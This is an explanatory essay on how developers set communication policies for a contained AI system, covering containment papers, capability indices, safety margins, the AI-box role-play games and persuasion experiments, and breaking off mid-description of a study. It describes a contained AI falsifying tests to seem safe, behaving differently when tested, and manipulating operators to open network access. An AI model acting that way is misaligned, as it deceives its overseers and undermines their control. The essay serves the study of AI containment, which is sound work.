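# Deciding who a contained AI system may communicate with, and through which channels, as its estimated capability rises

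## What a communication policy for a contained AI decides

AI developers have to test a new system before they know whether it is safe to use. During testing, they can keep it in a container, meaning the software, hardware and procedures that limit what the system can affect and what can reach it. A communication policy sets out which people or machines may exchange information with the contained system, and through which channels. A channel is any route by which information enters or leaves the container, such as a chat window, a log file or a network connection.

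Suppose a team finishes training a model this evening. Early scores suggest it is much more capable than the last one, and nobody knows what goals training gave it. Forty colleagues want to try it. Somebody has to decide tonight whether any of them may chat with it, whether its transcripts go onto the shared drive in the morning, and whether the contractor who maintains the dashboard may see the test scores.

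Anthropic faced a similar decision in February 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for unintended behaviour, before letting staff use a model widely, to get some assurance that it would not damage internal infrastructure. Staff got an early version on February 24. Testing then showed a large jump in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic decided against general release. It offered the model to a small number of partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only.

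### The container and the rules it enforces

An operator is a person authorized to question a contained system or read its output. A gatekeeper has the greater authority to loosen the container or release the system. In a small team, one person may well hold both roles unless a rule forbids it.

Much of what operators read comes from logs and metrics rather than conversation. A log is a record of what the system wrote, did or computed, which developers keep for people or other programs to read. A metric is a number that summarises the system's behaviour or training, such as a test score or an error rate. Conversation differs from both because the system sees a person's replies and can adapt its next message to them. Some proposals would restrict the system to being an oracle, which is an AI system designed to act only by answering questions.

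*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) distinguishes the containment mechanism, which the container supplies, from the policy, which the developers must supply. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at about human level on most cognitive tasks.) James Babcock's slides for a talk of the same title say the mechanism should run only the code the developers want, have no unexpected input or output channels, keep accurate logs, and include reliable tripwires, which are monitors that stop the system when something looks wrong. It should also make runs reproducible, resets secure, and tests isolated. Even with all these properties in place, the developers must still decide who should read the logs.

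Networking shows the division between setting a communication policy and enforcing it. Babcock expected real experiments to run on networked computers, since developers need to get work done, and he thought the likely compromise would be routers that limit where messages to the system come from and where its own messages go. A router can enforce a list of addresses exactly, but the people in charge must decide whether the night-shift technician's machine belongs on that list. The router can't correct a bad list, and even a flawless container will deliver a manipulative message to every reader the policy allows.

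The slides also give some guidance on drawing up the list. Babcock first considered how persuasive the system might be; the image classifiers and similar programs of the time posed no persuasion risk. He thought information was safer when the system controlled it less directly, or had optimised it for a known objective other than persuasion. He judged publishing material much riskier than showing it to developers. He gave no cut-off for any of these comparisons.

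### Two thresholds without numbers

The 2016 paper bases the policy on how intelligent the developers believe the system to be, and it sets two thresholds. Above the first, the developers should allow no two-way conversation with the system. Above the second, higher threshold, they should take great care even with logs and metrics.

The order fits Babcock's point about direct control. In a chat, the system writes every word for a reader whose reactions it can watch. A log may also contain text the system wrote, but the system gets no reply to learn from while it writes. The developers' own code calculates an error rate from the system's behaviour, so the system can influence that number only by behaving differently. Each step down gives the system less room to steer the reader but still leaves some, which is why there is a second threshold.

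Unlike the ban on conversation, the rule calling for "great care" can't be carried out by a team or checked by an auditor, at least until somebody specifies who reads which logs, in what form, and after what filtering.

A larger difficulty is that *The AGI Containment Problem* attaches no number, test or procedure to either threshold. The team with the new model would learn from it that some level of intelligence rules out chatting, but not how to tell whether their model has reached that level, how sure they need to be, or what to do if two tests disagree. The paper does warn that the tests for whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. The developers therefore need some rules in force before they take the first measurement.

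One can set the whole arrangement out as a function. Write *c* for the capability estimate, the developers' judgement of what the system can do, together with its margin of error. Write *t* for the degree of trust they have in its goals. The policy π takes these two inputs and returns a table with a row for each person or machine and a column for each channel:

π(*c*, *t*) = the set of permitted pairs (person, channel)

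In this notation, the 2016 rule concerns systems with low *t*. Above a level *c*₁, the column for two-way conversation is empty, so nobody may talk with the system. Above a higher level *c*₂, every entry under logs and metrics needs its own justification. Between the two levels, people may still read about the system. Because *c* is an estimate, developers who underrate the system will apply the table for a less capable one.

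In practice, the table does not always shrink as *c* rises, though it does under the 2016 rule. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill with software flaws, and gave it to the maintainers of important software for the same reason. Anthropic was partly concerned that outsiders would misuse the model to attack software, which is a danger whatever the model's own goals. A single table of permitted contacts can address both misuse and the model's own goals, but a team that forgets which of these led it to close a cell may reopen that cell on the wrong evidence.

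Companies sort their rules by stage as well as by estimated ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A stage is easy to observe, unlike an intelligence threshold.

### Why trust enters as well as capability

A system is untrusted, whatever its capability, if nobody has shown that its goals are safe. The term doesn't imply that there is evidence of bad goals. Every new model starts out untrusted because nobody has had time to check whether its goals are safe.

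It seems wrong for a communication policy to treat all equally capable systems alike, because their goals also matter. A weak system with bad goals can do little harm through a chat window. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a system that would not need a container at all. It would learn what people value and act to further it. It would also be corrigible, meaning that it would help its creators find and fix its faults, or at least not resist them. Babcock et al. doubted that developers would get this right on the first try, and saw containment as a way to test such designs, not as a lasting answer to the safety problem.

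Greater trust in a model does not always justify a looser communication policy. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially all available measures, but that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because the model was so capable. In a hypothetical case, an older model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks, averaging 1 unit of damage each time, while a newer model does so once in 100,000 tasks, averaging 100 units. The newer model misbehaves a tenth as often, but its expected damage per task is ten times higher, at 0.001 units instead of 0.0001.

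The two inputs also interact, because trust is harder to establish in a more capable system. Developers learn about a system's goals largely from its behaviour on tests, and Babcock and colleagues expected an unsafe AGI to have a motive for falsifying tests so that researchers would think it safe. A weak system could hardly manage this, but a strong one might, so a clean test record is poorer evidence for the strong systems where the policy depends most on trust. Tight restrictions do not help, because developers who read less of a system's output have less to judge it by.

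Evidence can lower the estimate of trust as well as raise it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long stretches. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It paused access because it had learned more about how the model behaved, not because the model had become more capable. Staff found the failures through limited contact with the model, so a policy of no contact would have kept them from learning about the failures this way.

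### From leakproof worlds to rules for testing

The idea of containing an AI comes partly from computer security. In 1973 Butler Lampson posed the "confinement problem" of how to run a program so that it cannot leak the information it handles. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described a much more ambitious version, which he called the "leakproof singularity". His ideal was to create advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape, study it there, and give it access to the real world only once it looked benign.

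Chalmers then argued that complete isolation is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is useless unless people can observe it, and observing it lets information out. He added that letting information in is also dangerous, because a system that knows something about people can work out how to influence them. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates the first point in terms of secrecy: for a completely imprisoned machine, all information about the real world is classified, so the machine cannot help with any real-world problem. Developers therefore have to choose how much contact to allow and with whom. Chalmers still thought isolation worthwhile for early systems, and he suggested relaxing it in stages, allowing limited communication first and direct access to the world later.

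*Leakproofing the Singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) posed this as a problem for computer scientists, named it the AI Confinement Problem, and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. According to the 2017 guidelines, the paper also classified levels of communication by the amount of information shared and introduced the idea of safe questions to put to an AGI. With that classification, a policy could set how much information is shared.

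*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the oracle and methods for controlling one, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) explained that even a perfectly boxed system can still affect the world through its answers, and explored restricted-answer protocols as a remedy. A communication policy should therefore treat the people who read the answers as part of the risk, however secure the box is. Informal role-plays known as the AI-box experiment, in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, had already suggested this risk.

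Most of this earlier work was about finding a container that could hold a superintelligence. The 2016 paper is about testing systems whose abilities and motives are uncertain, which is closer to a laboratory's daily work. For that reason, its communication policy varies with the system, and the developers set it.

The 2017 guidelines divided intelligence into separate abilities, including social manipulation, hacking and strategic planning, and matched each to the kind of threat it creates. This improves on a single scale because a system could be very good at programming but poor at persuasion, and the case for closing the chat window rests mainly on the risk of persuasion. The guidelines also considered what information to withhold, since personal details about the researchers, books on psychology or negotiation, and manuals for the software the system runs on could all help a system trying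 to escape. They acknowledged a conflict, because a system cannot learn what people value without information about people, which it could also use to manipulate them.

Babcock and colleagues noted that very few people need to interact directly with an AGI, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Those few people might then face extremely clever trickery. The guidelines also distinguish light, medium and heavy containment, largely by how much expense and inconvenience developers will accept. One task they left open was to find upper and lower bounds on an AGI's ability to discover particular kinds of security flaw at different levels of intelligence. Developers cannot apply thresholds like those of 2016 without measurements of this kind, and for the first of the two 2016 thresholds they would need to measure the AI's ability to persuade.

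## Estimating how capable the system is

A policy that depends on how intelligent a system is needs to define intelligence as something a team can measure. Babcock and colleagues gave the example of Deep Blue, which played superhuman chess but could not match people at even a simple game like tic-tac-toe. Its engineers could not have used a single intelligence score to judge whether it was safe to talk to. The separate abilities in Babcock and colleagues' 2017 guidelines come from a list of six in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

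### Six abilities and the channels they make dangerous

The guidelines mostly describe threats, such as an escape through a security flaw. A communication policy also has to identify the channel each threat would use. Matching the two gives roughly this:

| Ability | What it includes | Channels it makes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Two-way conversation above all, then any text a person reads |
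| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Network connections, and files that other software opens |
| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting towards distant goals | None by itself, but it adds to the danger of all the others |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Physical side effects of computing, such as power use |
| Economic productivity | Skills for paid intellectual work | Conversation with anyone who might want what the system can offer |
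| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research on improving minds | Code and results that developers feed back into AI systems |

Babcock and colleagues saw the last two abilities mainly as sources of leverage, since a system that had them could threaten people or make them attractive offers. Intelligence amplification also affects the capability estimate, because measurements of a system that helps to improve itself may be out of date within a month.

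If a model finds security flaws easily but argues badly, its developers have good reason to cut its network connections and to open the files it produces only on isolated machines, but much less reason to stop a researcher from chatting with it. One overall score would lead them to restrict all of these channels or none. So *c* in the policy function π(*c*, *t*) works better as a list of six estimates, each with its own margin of error.

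The guidelines pair strategizing with hacking because a system strong in both could plan an escape that exploits a security flaw. A team that scores each ability separately might pass a system that is moderately good at both. The guidelines offer no method for scoring abilities in combination.

### What a general index can tell developers

Few teams have six good measurements, but most have plenty of benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.) The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and it deals with a practical nuisance: strong models get nearly everything right on an easy benchmark, weak models get nearly everything wrong on a hard one, and many pairs of models have never taken the same test. The method estimates a capability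 *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark at the same time, using the relation

expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score about one half. The method includes no assumption about how capability grows over time, so any trend in the results comes from the data. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

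In November 2026 Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The five-point gain equals more than four months of growth at the faster rate.

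These scores have errors of a few points. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ran from 140.5 to 157.8, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the current rate. Scores also change after publication, because they come from a fit across all models and benchmarks, which can shift when new results arrive. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, and by November GPT-6 Astra scored 169. A laboratory that sets a policy limit as an index score should record which version of the scale the limit refers to.

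Lee also split the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A policy tied to the overall score would have restricted Astra more tightly, even though Fable 5.1 was better at software engineering, which is closer to hacking than mathematics is.

Benchmarks can also differ from practical work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) pointed out that benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and calibrate them against earlier AI instead of people, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. They gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

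Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November. The two in the title roughly tie on the index. On the graded work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks came from one small organisation, and other tasks might have given a smaller gap or reversed it. Still, a team with only the index score would have had no warning of a difference this large.

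Even this more realistic test helps little in deciding whether to allow a conversation. It measures something close to economic productivity, and a model can draft a good research article without being able to persuade an engineer to do anything.

### Persuasion in the companies' own frameworks

The first threshold of 2016 depends on a test of persuasion, but the largest companies have not agreed on whether to measure persuasion as a danger. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked it as one of four categories of catastrophic risk and graded each from low to critical. Persuasion was graded critical if a model's content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk, so a persuasion grade above medium could have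 kept a model off the market.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category because it judged that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or beyond remedy. A harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced. He agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI in many ways, but thought OpenAI still had a responsibility of its own.

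All three measures are aimed at customers who use a model to influence the public, whereas a laboratory with a contained system worries about the model influencing its staff. Persuading an operator to open a network connection, even if that removed the barrier preventing a disaster, could hardly meet the test for severe harm by itself, because opening the connection does not directly kill anyone. The 2025 framework covers part of this problem under other names. Its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or help). Another category covers models that undermine their safeguards, for instance by deception. OpenAI listed both categories as areas for research and set no High or Critical capability level for either.

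Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a harmful-manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, over the course of their interactions with the model, and so cause harm on a severe scale. This is closer to the situation of an operator in a long conversation, although Google DeepMind still had malicious users in mind.

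OpenAI has since returned manipulation to its written policies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law and applies alongside the Preparedness Framework, lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The framework sets out tiers of capability, with examples, for the first three but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after deployment may deal with the risk better than testing beforehand.

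That may be reasonable for election interference, but it doesn't help people who are deciding who can talk to an undeployed system. They would have to set their own test and limit. Experiments on persuading members of the public could be a starting point, but a limit meant for voters might be badly wrong for a few trained operators who know what they are dealing with and talk to the same system for weeks.

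### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly over a much simpler yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the passage has *N* tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that did come at position *i*, then

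loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ

perplexity = 2^loss

Loss is measured here in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/2 to one token in a text and 1/8 to the next. The losses are 1 bit and 3 bits, so the average loss is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity indicate better prediction.

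Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that developers' other methods mostly make use of what this training produces. He published OpenAI's measurements and proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone.

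Pachocki wanted to use perplexity to pace the whole industry, but a laboratory could also use it in its communication policy. Measuring perplexity requires no conversation, because the model scores existing text and only a number has to leave the container. The measurement is also available early, before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

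Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected to loss as the basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards a model for good results and teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. He also argued that laboratories could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

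Lorica pointed out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is about 19 months of progress, almost none of which appeared in the loss figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw the same pattern over a longer period in OpenAI's graph, which showed little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Epoch AI scored those two models at 126 and 153. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so pretraining loss was more informative about 2026 than about the years before it.

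In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much models could still improve under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result held whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture. He was unsure whether it would apply to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a limit left those companies no way to improve their models except at fixed perplexity.

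Comparing models from different laboratories is even harder, partly because they may split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000 bits, but one splits it into 500 tokens and the other into 250. The first model has a loss of 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4, while the second has a loss of 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 16. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but the choice of test text would still affect the comparison.

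In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) listed four weaknesses that Pachocki himself had named: laboratories are hard to compare, perplexity is not linked to tests that developers can act on, progress also happens outside pretraining, and the floor below which perplexity cannot fall is unknown. They added that developers could game the measure. For example, a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that model would predict ordinary text badly. They still thought a limit would be good, though less good than other proposals.

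Several of these objections matter less inside one laboratory. A team comparing its own successive models can keep the test text and the tokens the same, and it has nothing to gain from misleading itself unless its members badly want permission to talk to the new model. The omission of reinforcement learning is still a serious gap. An unusually low loss gives a team reason to restrict contact before anyone has spoken to the model, but an ordinary loss would be poor grounds for relaxing restrictions, since o3 also had an ordinary loss.

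### Testing before anyone knows that testing is safe

*The AGI Containment Problem* warns about unsafe tests. This warning points to a circular problem, because developers need the capability estimate to decide how much contact to allow, and they get the estimate largely through contact. The problem is worst for persuasion. A mathematics test can run inside the container and return only a score, but a persuasion test requires someone to persuade, so the team has to expose people to the system to find out whether doing so is safe.

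The problem is worse when developers don't expect the system to be so capable. The 2016 paper suggests that the first system with human-level general intelligence might have been designed for a narrower range of tasks, such as getting high scores at Super Mario Brothers, so its developers would run the early experiments without the precautions they would otherwise take. A container therefore has to work even when the system inside is much more intelligent than anyone expected.

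Developers can reduce the circularity, though probably not remove it. They can start with measurements that don't expose anyone to the system's output, such as loss and automatically marked tests, and use human readers only if those measurements indicate low enough capability. They can also run the persuasion test on a weaker version of the model and extrapolate from the results. The 2016 paper also proposed testing the container without the AI, by holding events in which a security researcher takes its place in a mock container, but a human stand-in can't reveal what a more capable system would do.

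Test results also tend to understate what a model can do, because someone may later get more out of it with different tools or instructions. OpenAI tries to come close to the maximum by testing at the most capable settings, with a version that hardly ever refuses and the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). Even so, it treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Where OpenAI suspects underperformance and cannot overcome it, its 2025 framework calls for a conservative upper bound in place of the measured score. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out.

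### How much room to leave

A team can build this caution into its arithmetic. Let *E* be the latest estimate, *g* the expected growth per year, Δ the time to the next test in years, ε the error, and *L* the level at which contact becomes too dangerous. The team restricts contact when

*E* + *g*Δ + 2ε ≥ *L*

Suppose the limit *L* is 180 on the Epoch index, an invented figure. Growth is 14 points a year, the team tests every three months, and the error is 3 points. The growth allowance is 14 × 0.25 = 3.5 points and the error allowance is 6, so the restriction begins at 180 − 3.5 − 6 = 170.5. It would already apply to a model with Fable 5.2's measured score of 174, six points below the limit.

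How often the team tests makes a large difference. The restriction would begin at about 172.8 with monthly tests and at 160 with yearly tests. Testing more often therefore gives the team more freedom to work with the model, but it also increases the contact that testing involves.

Doubling the error allows for sources of error that the 90% interval of 3 points either side leaves out. The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in fitting the index, not a test that failed to bring out what the model could do or a model that improved much faster than the trend. If the interval covered every source of error and errors followed a bell curve, there would be only about one chance in 2,000 that the true score was more than 6 points above the estimate, and doubling might be excessive.

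Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026, did improve faster. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. "Hacking", one of the six abilities, is therefore two abilities that improved separately.

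If the ability to exploit flaws grew by 14 points a year on a scale like the index, a jump equal to seven months of growth would be about 8.2 points. A model at 170.4 would be just under the point where the restriction begins. Three months of ordinary growth plus a jump of this size would bring its successor to about 182, past the limit, before the team's next test. On Anthropic's version of the general index, Mythos Preview was only about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, and a jump of that size would have brought the successor to 179.7, just within the limit. The same margin would have been just enough for overall capability but too small for exploiting flaws, the ability that worried Anthropic most. A team that keeps separate estimates should therefore set a separate margin for each, and a larger one for abilities that have jumped before.

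The growth rate is itself a guess. A team that kept using the older rate of 6 points a year after reasoning models arrived would have allowed 1.5 points per quarter when it needed 3.5. The 2017 guidelines also describe a "hard takeoff", in which capability rises very rapidly after some critical point, perhaps because the system has become good enough at AI research to improve itself. Experts disagree about whether this will happen, but if it did, a margin calculated from past growth would be far too small, and the quarterly test would come too late.

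## When two-way conversation should be forbidden

A team usually has to decide whether to allow two-way conversation before it knows how persuasive the contained system is. The system can also try to influence people through one-way messages such as reports and logs, so forbidding conversation is worthwhile only if conversation gives the system something those messages do not.

### What a system gains from a reply

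Suppose a system under test is trying to get an operator to switch on a network connection, and the operator might refuse for any one of eight equally likely reasons. In a written report, the system has to guess the reason, so a report that answers only one has a one-in-eight chance of answering the right one. In a chat, the system can ask questions, and three answers that each rule out half of the remaining reasons will identify the right one.

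A chat also lets the system try again. An operator who rejects an argument often explains why, and the system can use that explanation in its next argument. Over days or weeks, the operator may come to like the system or feel grateful for its help. Bargaining depends on replies too, because an offer is far more tempting when the system can find out what the operator wants and adjust the terms.

The risks of two-way conversation depend on information flowing into the container. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues proposed withholding psychology books and personal details about researchers, but warned that a more sophisticated system could learn psychology from novels or by experiment. A chat makes such experiments easy, because the system can send a message and see how the person responds. Babcock and colleagues thought hiding information from a contained system was more feasible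 than hiding it in ordinary computer security, since researchers control everything the system learns from. They suggested a content filter to catch sensitive material in large datasets and, at a higher level of containment, measures to stop the system accumulating information about its researchers between runs.

It is uncertain how much a system could learn from very little data, and the guidelines present two opposing views. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out a great deal from so little, while Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

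The general part of the advice comes too late for today's language models, because developers have already trained them on enormous amounts of text, including plenty of psychology. A team can still withhold details about its own people, but operators can easily reveal them in ordinary chat. An operator who types "I'll ask Priya when she's back on Monday" has revealed who makes the decision and that she is away until Monday.

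### The AI-box experiment

*The AGI Containment Problem* bases its ban on conversation partly on a role-playing game that Yudkowsky devised in 2002. People kept telling him that they could refuse to release a boxed AI, whatever it said. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat, with the other person as gatekeeper, and to pay them if they kept the AI boxed.

He wrote down full rules after the first two games. The players talk for at least two hours, and only the gatekeeper can release the AI. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper does so knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does obtaining something a real AI could use to escape. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, but may lie freely. The AI player also decides the result of any test within the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer,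 the AI player can say that the AI has produced one.

The gatekeeper has to keep talking and may not consult friends or a committee, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and can drop out of character. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that people who heard about a win could not tell themselves that the argument would have failed on them.

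Yudkowsky won the first game against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for a stake of $10, and the second against David McFadzean that July for $20. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he described three more games, played after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first of these and lost the next two, which left him with three wins in five games. He then stopped playing, partly because he disliked how he behaved when he started to lose.

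Other people's results are mixed. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. He and Yudkowsky each won many of their games but not all. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. He also had three losses, according to the titles of his other posts, and he thought the AI player usually lost. *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* describes a game, played without money at stake, that the gatekeeper won.

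In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a more recent gatekeeper, Datawitch, expected to win easily but lost. The game lasted about four hours, with no money at stake. The opponent lived with Datawitch and knew them well.

These games are poor evidence about how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, his three wins would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for his success rate. The sample wasn't random, because in the early games he chose people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine losing, and the later players volunteered with their own money. A reader of Datawitch's post suspected that gatekeepers who win as expected often don't report it. If so, the published games overstate how often gatekeepers lose.

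The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking why anyone gave in. Another reader pointed out that a gatekeeper might agree to announce a loss to draw attention to the dangers of AI. One person read the log of Tuxedage's win and confirmed that it followed the rules. The Alignment Forum page lists a log from another pair of players, but Yudkowsky has published none of his. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

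Every gatekeeper also knew that a human was typing and that releasing the "AI" would harm nobody, which probably made giving in easier. But the persuader had only human abilities and, in most games, only a few hours. These differences bias the results in opposite directions, so nobody can use them to calculate a failure rate for a real laboratory. If the players reported honestly, though, the games refute the claim that prompted them, that anyone who has firmly decided to say no will keep saying it.

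### What controlled experiments have measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) later tested AI persuasion on many more people, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

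Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the model. Conversation moved opinion further than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that reading moved opinion by about 7 points and talking by about 10, so a short text with no chance to reply had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

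The gap may even overstate the value of two-way exchange, because seven turns of conversation probably contained far more than 200 words, and the models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Telling the model the participant's starting opinion, age, politics and similar details added only 0.43 points on average. This suggests that basic facts about an operator would help a system less than one might fear, but it doesn't measure the effect of adapting during a conversation, which every model could do. Tuxedage believed that knowing the gatekeeper personally made the AI player much stronger, but his evidence was a handful of games, and friends know far more about each other than age and politics.

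In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a model or a person. The human persuaders included members of the public, selected as the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

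| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI was limited to about the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

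In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. AI can therefore change people's actions as well as their stated opinions, at least when the action costs little and is respectable.

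People don't usually talk to a chatbot to be persuaded. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working assistant and had participants use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive chat about the policy.

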